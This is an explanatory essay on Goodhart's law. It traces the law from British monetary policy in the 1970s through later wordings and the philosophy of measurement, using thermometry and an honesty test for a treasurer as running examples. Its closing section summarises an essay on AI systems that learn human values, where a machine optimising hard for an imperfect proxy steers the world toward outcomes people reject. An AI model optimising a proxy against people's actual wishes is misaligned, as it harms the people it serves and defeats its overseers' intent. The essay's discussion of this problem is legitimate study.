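# Goodhart's law, the claim that every measure is a proxy, and the measurement of character and trustworthiness

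## What Goodhart said, and how it became a general law

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent seventeen years as a monetary adviser at the Bank of England and who stated it at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Most people know a later, looser version, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People cite that version in arguments about school examinations, hospital waiting times and citation counts. They also use it to object to judging people's honesty by any visible sign, since dishonest people can learn to show whatever sign the judges look for.

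How much that objection can carry depends on what the law claims, and the wordings in circulation claim rather different things.

### A treasurer and a test score

Suppose a small housing association has to choose a treasurer. Its members care only about honesty with money, which they cannot observe. Their only evidence is each applicant's score out of 100 on a written honesty test.

The members' *goal*, G, is what they care about, which here is the honesty of the person they appoint. An *indicator* is any observable sign, numerical or not, by which they might judge the goal, such as a warm reference from a former employer. A numerical indicator, such as the test score, is a *measure*, M. When the members rank applicants by score because they cannot rank them by honesty, the score is a *proxy*, meaning that it stands in for the goal. Once they announce that the post will go to the top scorer,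 the score is also a *target*, because a decision now depends on it and applicants have a reason to care about it.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If an applicant scores 80 on Monday and 55 on Thursday, and nothing in her life has changed, the test has poor reliability. *Validity* is how well a measure tracks what it is supposed to track. Psychologists often state it as the correlation between M and G, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. A test can be very reliable but barely valid, for instance if it measures vocabulary instead. Low reliability, however, limits validity. In the standard theory of mental tests, validity can be no higher than the square root of reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.64 has a validity of at most 0.8.

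A validity figure describes the people and conditions it came from. Suppose researchers gave the test to volunteers with nothing at stake and found a correlation of 0.5 with honest conduct. The association then starts hiring on the score, and applicants buy a coaching book. Coaching raises their scores without changing their honesty, which is called *gaming*. If the correlation among applicants drops to 0.2, the drop is a *Goodhart effect*, a weakening of the link between proxy and goal when people optimise the proxy. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people select for a measure or push it up.

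A test with a validity of 0.2 may still be worth using, since it beats drawing lots. *Proxy failure* is worse, because pursuing the proxy sets back the goal itself. That would happen here if practised liars took all the top marks and the association ended up with a less honest treasurer than it had before testing began. Loose discussions of Goodhart's law often confuse a weaker link between proxy and goal with damage to the goal.

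### British money, 1971 to 1975

The relationship that failed Goodhart concerned how much money people and firms hold. Economists had found that they held more when incomes rose and somewhat less when interest rates rose. Goodhart and Crockett surveyed the estimates in *The importance of money*, a Bank of England research paper from 1970. The estimates were usually summarised as an interest-elasticity, the percentage change in money balances that goes with a one per cent change in the interest rate, and most lay between −0.1 and −1.0. At −1.0, a rise in the rate from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent would go with a fall of £1,500 million in money balances. At −0.1, the fall would be £150 million.

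That is a wide range, but money and incomes had moved closely together over the long run. A central bank that trusts such a relationship can set interest rates to bring the stock of money to the level it wants, and expect spending and prices to follow.

Goodhart and Crockett were already uneasy about this. For years the Bank had tried to keep interest rates steady. When incomes rose, people sold bonds to get cash, which pushed rates up. The Bank then bought some of those bonds to hold rates down, which put more money into circulation. Part of the correlation between money and incomes was therefore a by-product of how the Bank operated. It could not show how strongly money affected incomes, and it might not last if the Bank changed its methods. If the authorities made an abrupt change in how they operated, Goodhart and Crockett wrote, "the old-established regularities might cease to apply".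 They had given the substance of Goodhart's law, and a reason for it, five years before Goodhart's Sydney paper.

Policy changed abruptly in May 1971. Until then the authorities had capped bank lending directly, and the large London banks had run a cartel that fixed the rates they paid on deposits and charged on loans. The reform abolished both the caps and the cartel, and left the authorities to control credit through interest rates and dealings in the bond market. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, reviewed the Bank's files on the episode. In February 1971 he had forecast that the Bank could not closely control the money stock in any one quarter without "really violent interest rate variations", but could manage reasonably well over the medium term. In the paper it sent to the Treasury, the Bank relied on a more reassuring econometric finding, that imposing the caps had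 had no statistically significant effect on M3, the broad measure of money, which counts interest-bearing deposits as well as cash and current accounts. The Bank reasoned that removing the caps should therefore have no effect either.

M3 then grew far faster than the equations implied. Over six months in 1973 it rose at an annualised rate of almost 30 per cent, and by about £1,000 million more than officials had forecast.

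Goodhart's explanation was that the equations left out the spread between the loan rate and the deposit rate. Most companies held deposits and also had unused overdraft facilities, and they could pay a bill from either. Which was cheaper depended on the spread. The cartel had kept the spread constant over the whole period of the data, so statisticians could not estimate its effect. After 1971 the banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates while holding loan rates down. The spread narrowed and at times turned negative, and a company could then make money by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan with another. This practice, known in the business as the merry-go-round, added to bank lending and to M3 without financing anything. The Bank could also require banks to lodge special deposits with it, which was meant to reduce their funds, but the banks then competed to replace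 those funds and narrowed the spread further.

Goodhart still thinks much of the growth in M3 was artificial. He also grants that Britain had a real and unsustainable boom in those years, and that ministers' unwillingness to raise interest rates contributed to it.

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies says that the measure of money that grew out of control was M0, the narrowest one, made up of cash and the banks' reserves. This is a mistake, though it does not affect his argument. In Goodhart's account, M3 grew out of control, while M1, which is cash plus current accounts, stayed close to the path that the earlier equations implied. Before the reform, Goodhart had urged his colleagues to watch M1 because he expected money to move in and out of M3 for reasons that had little to do with the economy, but the Bank did not switch.

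The statistical relationship involving M3 would probably have broken down even if no official had been watching M3. The reform directly changed the reward for holding interest-bearing deposits, which M3 counts and M1 mostly leaves out. The companies on the merry-go-round wanted the interest and did not care what M3 was. The relationship for M3, the official yardstick, broke down while the one for M1 remained stable, but this contrast is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that pressure on a measure ruins it.

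Goodhart drew on this experience in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 (reprinted in 1984). The paper starts from the 1971 reform, and he describes the attempt to run the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He stated the law in passing, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

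Goodhart has since played the remark down. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also told an interviewer, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. His observation went beyond Britain. Several central banks had targeted whichever monetary aggregate had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the ones the banks had chosen had broken down the worst.

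"Limited" seems a fair word for this evidence. West Germany published the first monetary target only in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, so the targets had had little time to do damage. The oil shock also came in those years. Some of the pattern would appear even without any pressure, because when someone picks the steadiest-looking of several relationships, it looks that steady partly by chance.

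### From a regularity to a measure

Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two things, whether or not either is hard to measure. The M3 figures for 1973 may have been a good count of deposits, but the inference from deposits to spending failed. Goodhart also hedges his claim with "tend to" and limits it to regularities that somebody has already observed. The claim does not require that anyone be trying to look good.

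Two decades later, Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, applied Goodhart's remark about steering an economy to institutions that hold people to numbers. He gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", dropping Goodhart's hedge and his reference to a statistical regularity. He also added a cause, since he saw the law as the inevitable corollary of accountability. He took accountability to be a modern invention, distinct from the older notion of responsibility, the duty to look after what others have put in your charge.

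The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the famous version a year later, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) points out, but people often attribute her words to Goodhart and overlook them both. Her wording implies that the measure was good beforehand, which Hoskin's does not. Her example also adds a new point, that the more students and teachers come to expect a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree), the less the grade separates one student from another.

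That can happen without any cheating. If teaching improves until nearly everyone earns a 2.1, the grade is accurate about each student but useless for telling them apart. If every applicant for treasurer scores 95, the scores don't help the association decide whom to appoint, whether the applicants all bought the coaching book or are all honest. Under Goodhart's own wording, the association would instead expect the correlation of 0.5 found among volunteers to shrink once it hires on the score. Under Hoskin's, it would expect the test to become a bad measure because applicants are held accountable for their scores.

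Different evidence would count against each of these predictions. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the effects now called Goodhart's law into four kinds. They likewise note that later writers have read the original more broadly than it was worded.

### Campbell, Ravetz and Lucas

Others had similar ideas, some of them earlier. The best known is Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make social decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell probably came up with the idea before Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969.

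Whether that is right depends on which version of Goodhart's law is meant. Campbell has a strong claim to priority over the popular version, about measures and targets, because he was writing about corrupted indicators more than twenty years before Hoskin and Strathern. His claim over the statistical version is weaker. Goodhart and Crockett had published its core by 1970, and their reasoning does not involve corruption. Campbell's law also includes two claims that are missing from Goodhart's sentence. The first is that the damage grows with the use of the indicator, so light use should do little damage. The second is that the activity itself is harmed as well as the number, which puts the law nearer to proxy failure than to a mere weakening of the link.

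In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz considered the problem from the worker's side. When a task's goals are too complex and subtle for any formal requirement to capture, he argued, a skilled person can meet the requirement while serving his own ends at the expense of the task. Ravetz described gaming and identified the jobs most exposed to it, but he did not state a law. By his description, looking after other people's money under a simple checklist would plausibly be one of those jobs.

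The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is the idea closest to Goodhart's own sentence. People's behavior depends partly on the policy in force, so a government cannot use relationships estimated under one policy to predict what would happen under another. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the shared idea with wedding rings. Sales of rings really do predict births a year or so later. But a government that restricted the sale of rings to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation would break down without anyone deceiving anyone, because it depends on customs that the policy would give people a reason to drop.

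According to Steele, the two differ in that Lucas offered a way around the problem and Goodhart's sentence does not. Lucas proposed basing the analysis on relationships that a change of policy will not disturb, which means working out in advance how rational people will respond to the change. In the treasurer's case, the association would ask how applicants will behave once they know that the post depends on the score, rather than how scores were related to honesty among volunteers.

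In his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart accepts that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but thinks the law is somewhat more general, for a reason the popular version also misses. People who set a target usually want to be able to say they met it, so they may change their own behaviour, or ignore it when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the result. A selection committee that has told the members it found a scientific honesty test is in the same position and has little desire to learn that the winner was coached.

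### Why the popular version is false as it stands

Davies thinks that the slide from "statistical regularity" to "measure" lost Goodhart's point. His counterexample is a thermostat, which both measures a room's temperature and targets it. Temperature plainly remains a good measure of what the thermostat is controlling, although the popular version of the law implies that it should not. Similarly, a count of smallpox infections still shows whether a campaign to eliminate smallpox is working, even though the campaign aims to bring the count to zero. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that Goodhart cannot sensibly be cited as an opponent of targets, because he advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting.

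The thermostat also shows how the two wordings differ. In a house with a hand-fed stove, burning more fuel goes with warmer rooms. If a thermostat holds the rooms at 20 degrees, fuel use rises and falls with the weather while the temperature stays constant, so the correlation between fuel and warmth disappears. An observed regularity has collapsed under control, much as Goodhart described, but the thermometer still measures temperature as well as it did before.

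Davies himself reads the law as being about policy built on proxies for the internal state of a complex system, which no one can observe directly. The money stock was such a proxy. The Bank wanted less M3 only because it took M3 to be connected with prices and spending, which it wanted to steady. Central banks have since largely given up such intermediate targets and aim at inflation itself. Davies allows that inflation figures may be inaccurate, but he regards that as a separate problem.

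Some of his readers were not persuaded. One replied to the later post that a government can count only the smallpox cases that somebody detects or reports, and could lower the figure by testing less or by frightening the people who file the reports. Another called consumer-price inflation a very indirect measure of anything, and noted that nobody would want a central bank to compile the index that the public uses to judge it.

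These replies weaken the neat division between a proxy and the thing itself, and they raise the question of whether any measurement is more than a proxy. If officials hide cases because their superiors have set a target for cases, the measure has gone bad by becoming a target, even if we call the problem one of accuracy. But the thermostat is still a counterexample, because nobody in an ordinary household has a motive to fool it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every measure. The popular version therefore holds only as a warning about situations in which somebody has both the means and a motive to change the reading without changing the thing being measured.

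Davies concludes that people who set targets should target what they care about, not something they believe is related to it, even if the substitute is much easier to measure. He does not claim that this guarantees success, since people can undermine control systems in many other ways, but he thinks it would dispose of some familiar complaints. For example, he would rather call "teaching to the test" "not testing for the outcomes you want". By the same principle, the housing association should drop its questionnaire and find out how each applicant has handled other people's money, which is closer to what it cares about, though still not honesty itself.

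## Is every measurement a proxy?

Davies's advice to target the thing itself assumes that we can measure it. One of his readers objected that we can measure almost everything only indirectly. If that holds without exception, the housing association is only replacing one proxy with another when it stops using the questionnaire and looks instead at how applicants have handled other people's money.

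Philosophers of science have an argument that seems to lead to the conclusion that every measurement is a proxy, and their standard example is the thermometer. This is awkward for Davies, who used a thermostat as his counterexample to the popular version of Goodhart's law.

### The problem of nomic measurement

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, gives it in four steps:

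1. We want to measure a quantity, X.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y.
3. The inference needs a law that gives a value of X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. We cannot discover or test that law by experiment, because we would need to know the values of X as well as those of Y.

None of these steps is about proxies. To conclude that every measurement is a proxy, we also have to assume that every quantity is like X, and that a reading from which we infer X counts as a proxy for X.

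We can make a thermometer from a glass tube of mercury by marking the level in melting ice as 0 and the level in boiling water as 100, then dividing the distance between them into a hundred equal steps. Those steps stand for equal steps of temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. If we make two more thermometers the same way, one with alcohol and one with water, all three must agree at 0 and 100, but they disagree in between. When the mercury stands at 50, the alcohol stands at 44 and the water at 26. At most one of them can be right, and it seems that we would have to know the real temperature to say which.

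In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, thought he had another way to find the real temperature. If he mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing point and at the boiling point, the mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between the two. That was 40 on his scale, which ran from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. Mercury came closest of the seven liquids he tried, and he concluded that nature had plainly given it to us for making thermometers.

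But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The English chemist John Dalton had a theory of heat that implied such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy had one that implied they were cooler. To settle the matter, someone would have had to measure how much heat water takes up at different temperatures, which would have required a thermometer they could trust.

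Even the two fixed marks on a thermometer were hard to establish. The Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, when the boiling points marked on the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The airless water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Later experimenters got a steadier mark by holding the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, at a specified pressure.

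### Trusting a thermometer without seeing temperature

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, without trying to settle which thermometer was correct. His test assumes only that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the temperature.

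Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed. When the air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers, which show temperature by the pressure of the air inside them, agreed much more closely. Regnault filled them with air at different densities and heated them to about 340°C, and their readings stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. But when he compared air with a different gas, the gap grew to almost 3 degrees at about 320°C, so he could not conclude that gas thermometers in general agree this closely.

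Regnault was checking reliability, in the sense used earlier for the honesty test. He used the check to eliminate candidates, which is legitimate because an unreliable measure cannot have high validity, but it could not prove that the remaining candidate was valid. He never showed that air expands evenly with temperature, and instruments can agree with one another while sharing an error. If two types had each passed his test and then disagreed, he could not have used it to choose between them. His method was also not entirely free of circularity, since his air thermometer had a mercury thermometer inside it. The NYU notes defend this by saying that he used the mercury thermometer only to correct for the small amount of air in some thin tubes, where an error would hardly have affected the result.

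Over a longer period, investigators started from an inherited standard, used it to build a better one, and then used the better one to correct the first. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids rise in a tube roughly in step with how warm things feel, and made instruments that showed which of two things was warmer. They then trusted the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. Isaac's *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019) gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

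Measurements of mercury's freezing point show a later stage of this process. Henry Cavendish designed an experiment to find the freezing point, but he had to assume that mercury keeps shrinking regularly until it freezes, which nobody had shown. Claude Pouillet later measured temperatures in the same range with an air thermometer, several alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, a device that turns a temperature difference into an electric current. These instruments work on different principles, and their readings converged on about −40°C. Any one of them might have been wrong, but the shared answer could be badly wrong only if they all erred in the same direction by about the same amount.

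William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines instead of the behaviour of a particular liquid or gas. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, his experiments with James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale. Scientists then had a theoretical reason to trust air thermometers, in addition to their record of consistency.

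Step 4 is therefore true but weaker than it sounds. Nobody can test the law by itself against X, but people can test it together with their other beliefs about heat. If the results clash, they know that the law or at least one of those beliefs is wrong, even if they don't know which. The fewer other beliefs a test relies on, the easier it is to find the error, which is why Regnault's comparison of like with like was better than De Luc's mixtures.

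### Does any measurement escape?

The American physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, temperature is what you get by carrying out the agreed procedure with the agreed thermometer. Operationalism leaves no hidden quantity to infer from the reading, so the problem of nomic measurement does not arise and no measurement is a proxy.

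A serious drawback of strict operationalism is that it removes the distinction between a goal and its measure, which Goodhart effects and gaming both require. If the housing association defined honesty as the score on its test, a coaching book that raised the scores would make the applicants more honest, and it would make no sense to complain that the scores had stopped tracking honesty.

Another objection philosophers have raised is that operationalism makes every measuring procedure automatically reliable, according to Eran Tal's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Measurement in Science*. Operationalism also multiplies quantities, since Bridgman strictly counted length measured by ruler and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses as two quantities, although he let them share a name as long as the results agreed within experimental error. He later retreated, and by 1938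 he no longer claimed to have a complete theory of meaning, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, describe a practical problem with the manual that North American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. It defines each disorder by a checklist of symptoms and behaviours, which is supposed to help clinicians agree with one another. But patients who meet the same checklist can have quite different underlying conditions, and this makes the categories less useful for research. The checklists may have made diagnosis more reliable but less valid.

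An older reply is that temperature is measured by proxy but length and weight are not. In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell (not the Campbell of Campbell's law) distinguished fundamental measurement from derived measurement. Length and weight are fundamental because you can lay rods end to end or put weights together in a pan, so that combining the objects corresponds to adding their numbers, without measuring any other quantity. Temperature and density are derived because you measure temperature through volume, and density through mass and volume. If Campbell was right, rulers and balances measure directly, and not every measure is a proxy.

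In 1984, Henry Kyburg classed weighing on a balance as indirect measurement. Someone who weighs flour on an equal-arm balance looks at the angle of the arms and infers that the weights are equal, and that inference needs a law connecting weight with angle. Measuring with a ruler also relies on an assumption, that a rod keeps its length when we carry it across the room. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that if some force stretched everything equally, no experiment could reveal it. Rods also lengthen as they warm, so a careful measurement of length, the textbook case of direct measurement, has to correct for temperature.

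Kyburg counted some measurements as direct. Mineralogists rank minerals by hardness according to which will scratch which, without measuring any other quantity. But they have to infer a lasting difference between two minerals from what happened to two specimens on one occasion. Counting the coins in a cash box is about as direct as measurement gets, but the treasurer still relies on being able to tell real coins from counterfeits. Measurements like these involve an inference, though it is so safe that mentioning it would be pedantic.

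### Models and convergence

Since about 2000, philosophers have tended to accept the circle and explain why it does little harm. In what Tal calls model-based accounts, a measurement produces an *indication* and an *outcome*. The indication is the instrument's final state, such as the digits on a display or the ticks on a questionnaire. The outcome is a claim about the object, for example that its mass is 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68 per cent. People infer the outcome from the indication using a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings affect one another, so they can infer a different outcome from the same indication if they use a different model.

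Timekeeping shows how much measurement can depend on a model. Physicists define the second by the behaviour of caesium atoms at absolute zero. No laboratory can observe atoms at that temperature, so the operators of caesium clocks have to calculate how far their clocks depart from the ideal. They then use those clocks to calibrate more ordinary atomic clocks, and world time is a weighted average of the ordinary ones, calculated afterwards. A clock gets more weight if it has stayed close to the average in the past. Isaac, who describes the procedure, doubts that it is measurement at all, because its purpose is to coordinate people rather than discover a value. It still shows that experts can state how far a reading may be from the quantity without observing the quantity directly.

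Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, argues that "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring temperature?" cannot be answered separately, and that investigators refine their answers to both together. He thinks this circularity seems vicious only to someone who insists on starting without any assumptions. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) adds that experiments constrain the choice of standard. Conventionalists such as the physicist Ernst Mach had held that the choice of thermometer fluid was a matter of convention because there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly. Tal argues that they overlooked experiments like Regnault's, which gave people a reason to prefer air.

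Realists also hold that measurements converge because there is something for them to converge on. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, the chemist's standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin worked it out from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan got it from the electric charge on oil drops, where the same jitter blurred his results. Other physicists used the glow of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. All these methods relied on the assumption that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is not independent proof of that, but none relied on an assumed value for the constant. Isaac infers that the number reflects a fixed feature of the world, whatever happens to the theories around it.

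Chang disagrees, since he thinks that truth as correspondence to reality is out of reach. Tal has argued that when two methods fail to converge, we often cannot tell from the evidence whether one is inaccurate or they are measuring different things.

We don't have to settle this to answer the question about proxies. Chang, Tal, van Fraassen and Isaac all agree that a reading is different from a claim about the object, and that the step from one to the other can be better or worse. So calling every measurement a proxy is not much of a criticism. A clinical thermometer and a hand on the forehead are both proxies for body temperature, but the thermometer is a far better one.

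### Traits of character

Step 4 is more serious for honesty or any other psychological trait. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers at least gave roughly consistent readings of what was hot, but we have no instrument even that good to start from when measuring a trait.

Psychologists' main answer is *construct validity*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. A construct is a description of a trait that nobody can observe, together with a theory of how the trait should show itself. To validate a test, researchers work out what else should be true if it measures the trait, then check whether it is. If the association's questionnaire measures honesty with money, high scorers should return extra change more often than low scorers and leave fewer unexplained gaps in accounts they keep. Their scores should also agree with other tests of honesty and have little to do with vocabulary.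 Any one of these results could have another explanation, but a test that passed many different checks would deserve some trust, for much the same reason that Pouillet's −40°C did.

In practice, the theories have been too weak for this. Zhao reports in *Measuring the non-existent* that test developers found very few constructs with a theory as strong as Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. By 1980, Cronbach was complaining that a typical validation report had become "an unordered array of correlations", with no argument connecting them.

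Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what "valid" should mean. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. Others have required much less, including J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. On Guilford's definition, a questionnaire that predicts missing cash is valid for predicting missing cash, and there is no further question about whether it measures honesty.

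Zhao tests the two definitions against a case from Lorrie Shepard, about the entrance examination for American medical schools. Because schools use the examination, students planning to apply take more science and less of the humanities to raise their scores, and the examination then becomes worse at picking out those who will do well. Zhao thinks this is a problem for the stronger definition, since it is unclear how the relation between the scores and a real aptitude could have changed when students only chose different courses. A fairly natural answer is that scores depend on preparation as well as aptitude. The law f in step 3, which takes us from score to aptitude, therefore depends on the students as well as the examination, and holds only while their preparation stays roughly the same.

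*Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, by Larroulet Philippi, examines the unresolved dispute over whether psychology can repeat the success of thermometry. Optimists point out that temperature, too, was at first only ranked as hotter or colder, and that it took centuries to measure it as a quantity. Joel Michell, the best-known pessimist, replies that some attributes may have an order but no quantity. Ann might be more honest than Ben, and Ben more honest than Carl, without there being any fact about which gap is larger. Larroulet Philippi finds that the pessimists' arguments do not defeat the optimists, but he thinks it is now up to the optimists to show that they are right.

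That seems right, but it matters less for choosing a treasurer than for averaging honesty scores across a population, because a committee that wants the most honest applicant only needs to rank the applicants. Tal doubts that repeated correction can settle what a questionnaire about well-being should measure, because the question is partly ethical. The same is true of honesty, and this does affect the committee. Before anyone can check a test of honesty, they have to decide whether a tactful silence counts against an applicant.

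### Three things people call a proxy

So far, the word "proxy" has had three meanings. It can mean an instrument reading from which we infer the quantity we want, as we infer temperature from the level of mercury. It can also mean a different quantity that people track because it has tended to move with the one they want, as the Bank of England used M3 as a guide to spending and prices. And it can mean one component of a larger goal, as when a health ministry judges hospitals by their death rates.

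Concepts such as health, poverty and quality of life are hard to measure because they have many parts, and which parts matter depends on the purpose. Bradburn and colleagues borrow the term *Ballung* concepts for them, from the German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. One well-known hospital rating combines staffing, equipment, reputation among specialists, and results such as deaths and infections. A hospital can do well on some of these and badly on others, so whoever produces the rating must either report them separately or choose weights to combine them. Bradburn and colleagues argue that, for a large group of European countries with mixed results, there is no fact about which has the healthiest population.

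The argument from thermometers shows that every measurement relies on an instrument reading, if we count the eye of someone counting coins as an instrument. It doesn't show that every measurement uses a substitute for what we care about, or only a component of it, because it concerns only the gap between a quantity and its reading. A doctor treating heatstroke wants to lower the patient's temperature, so the thermometer's reading is a proxy for her goal only in the sense that it comes from an instrument. A doctor who suspects an infection also relies on the reading, but she is using temperature itself as a substitute for whether the patient is infected.

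The meaning of "proxy" can easily shift in the argument that every measure breaks down under pressure because every measure is a proxy and proxies break down under pressure. The first premise is true of instrument readings, but the usual evidence for the second, starting with Goodhart's, concerns substitutes. The argument therefore cannot show what the claim that every measure is a proxy implies for keeping or dropping a particular measure.

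Davies makes the opposite mistake in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, where he claims that inputs and outputs, such as smallpox cases or consumer-price inflation, are "not proxies for anything" and cannot be gamed. A count of smallpox cases is not a substitute for the goal of a vaccination programme. But it is still a measurement, and as his reader pointed out, officials can lower it without preventing a single case. Davies can call that inaccuracy and reserve Goodhart's name for substitutes, but he is still wrong that nobody can game the figure.

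Inflation is harder to place, because whether it is an output depends on whose goal we have in mind. A central bank whose legal duty is to keep inflation at 2 per cent has inflation as its goal and measures it with a price index. For a government that wants a prosperous country, stable prices are part of the goal, or perhaps only a substitute for it. One reader of Davies's post treated them as a substitute, suggesting that the link between 2 per cent inflation and a good economy may be breaking down because inflation is being controlled. Davies's rule, to target what you care about, is still good advice against targeting substitutes, but it can't be applied until someone has specified whose goal is meant.

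### A thermometer at the door

The same thermometer can serve both roles within an hour. In a clinic, a patient who feels ill lets a nurse take his temperature. The nurse infers from the display that his temperature is 39°C, and from his temperature that he probably has an infection. Neither inference is certain, and people can be ill without a fever or have a fever without being seriously ill. But the patient wants the nurse to reach the right conclusion, so he will probably mention any medicine he has taken for the fever.

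*Ethics and Job Apps* (Bierson, 2022) explains Goodhart's law with the example of a nurse who takes temperatures at the entrance to a meeting and has orders to turn away anyone with a fever. Someone who is ill but badly wants to attend will be strongly tempted to take acetaminophen (paracetamol) beforehand. His temperature falls to 37°C, the thermometer reads it correctly, and the nurse lets him in while he is still infected.

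The thermometer was right that his temperature was 37°C, and a more accurate one would have changed nothing. The check failed because it used temperature as a substitute for illness. Suppose that 10 of 100 people arriving are ill, and that 8 of the 10 have a fever. The check stops all 8 if nobody takes a tablet, but only 2 if 6 of them take one, even though every reading is still correct.

According to *Measurement Outside the Laboratory* (Boumans 2005), a measurement needs a relation between the phenomenon and the instrument that stays the same across the circumstances in which people use the instrument. This condition helps explain the difference. The relation between body temperature and the display holds both in the clinic and at the door, so the device is a good thermometer in both places. It is a good enough test for infection only in the clinic, because the rule at the door gives people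 a reason to interfere with the relation between infection and body temperature.

A person could also manipulate the instrument reading. In another of Bierson's examples, a child who wants to stay home from school dips the thermometer in hot water before showing it to his mother, so it shows the wrong temperature. In a variation, the child really is ill but has no fever. He knows his mother will believe he is ill only if he has a fever, so he takes a pill that gives him one. The reading is then accurate and his mother correctly concludes that he is ill, but he has still manipulated her. Bierson counts both as dishonest, the second because the child has deliberately given her bad evidence for a true conclusion.

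A better thermometer, or a nurse who keeps hold of it, would stop the hot-water trick but not the pill. If the nurse's job were to bring down dangerous fevers, a visitor who took acetaminophen before arriving would have done the job for her rather than gaming the reading. Davies's case for targeting the goal is strongest here, since a person who changes the reading by achieving the goal has done what the target was for.

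### When there may be no single quantity to find

All of this assumes, as step 1 does, that there is an X to measure. Regnault could rule out mercury because he assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. Charlie Steiner, in *Goodhart*, an essay about building AI systems that learn what people value, argues that there may be no single set of human values to measure.

Steiner contrasts two pictures. In the one he calls Absolute Goodhart, people have a single set of True Values, and a machine learns a close but imperfect proxy for them. If the machine then optimizes hard for the proxy, it will probably steer the world into states that score well on the proxy and badly on the True Values. The task looks hopeless because the machine has to learn the True Values almost exactly, and any error does serious harm. In the other picture, Relative Goodhart, there are no True Values. People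 are physical systems, and we have to choose a model of a person to say what she wants. Several models may fit the facts equally well, and all of them can be acceptable. We can then compare sets of inferred values only with each other, so what looked like a proxy diverging from the truth is two sets of inferred values diverging from each other.

The existence of several good models doesn't prove this. In 1800, several thermometers gave different readings in the middle of the scale, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that there was no true temperature there. But Steiner thinks that even complete knowledge of someone's brain could leave room for different conclusions about what she wants, so further measurement might have nothing to converge on. The thermometer example can't settle whether he is right, because that is a question about minds.

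He thinks proxies can still go badly wrong. A machine might model people in ways they would reject, or push the world into a state where describing people as having preferences no longer makes sense. He thinks a designer should avoid such extremes and let people have a say in how the machine models them. One commenter on the essay objected that the future always differs from the past, especially when machines are inventing new technologies, so sometimes every available option is unfamiliar.

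Steiner grants that the two pictures look alike on easy problems, where the acceptable models agree. Much of what the housing association wants to know is probably easy in this sense. On any reasonable account of honesty, a treasurer who pockets the rent is dishonest, and a test that ranks her highly is wrong. A treasurer who backdates a receipt so that a struggling tenant can keep his flat is a harder case. Two sensible committees that knew all the facts could rank her differently, and there may be no true score.

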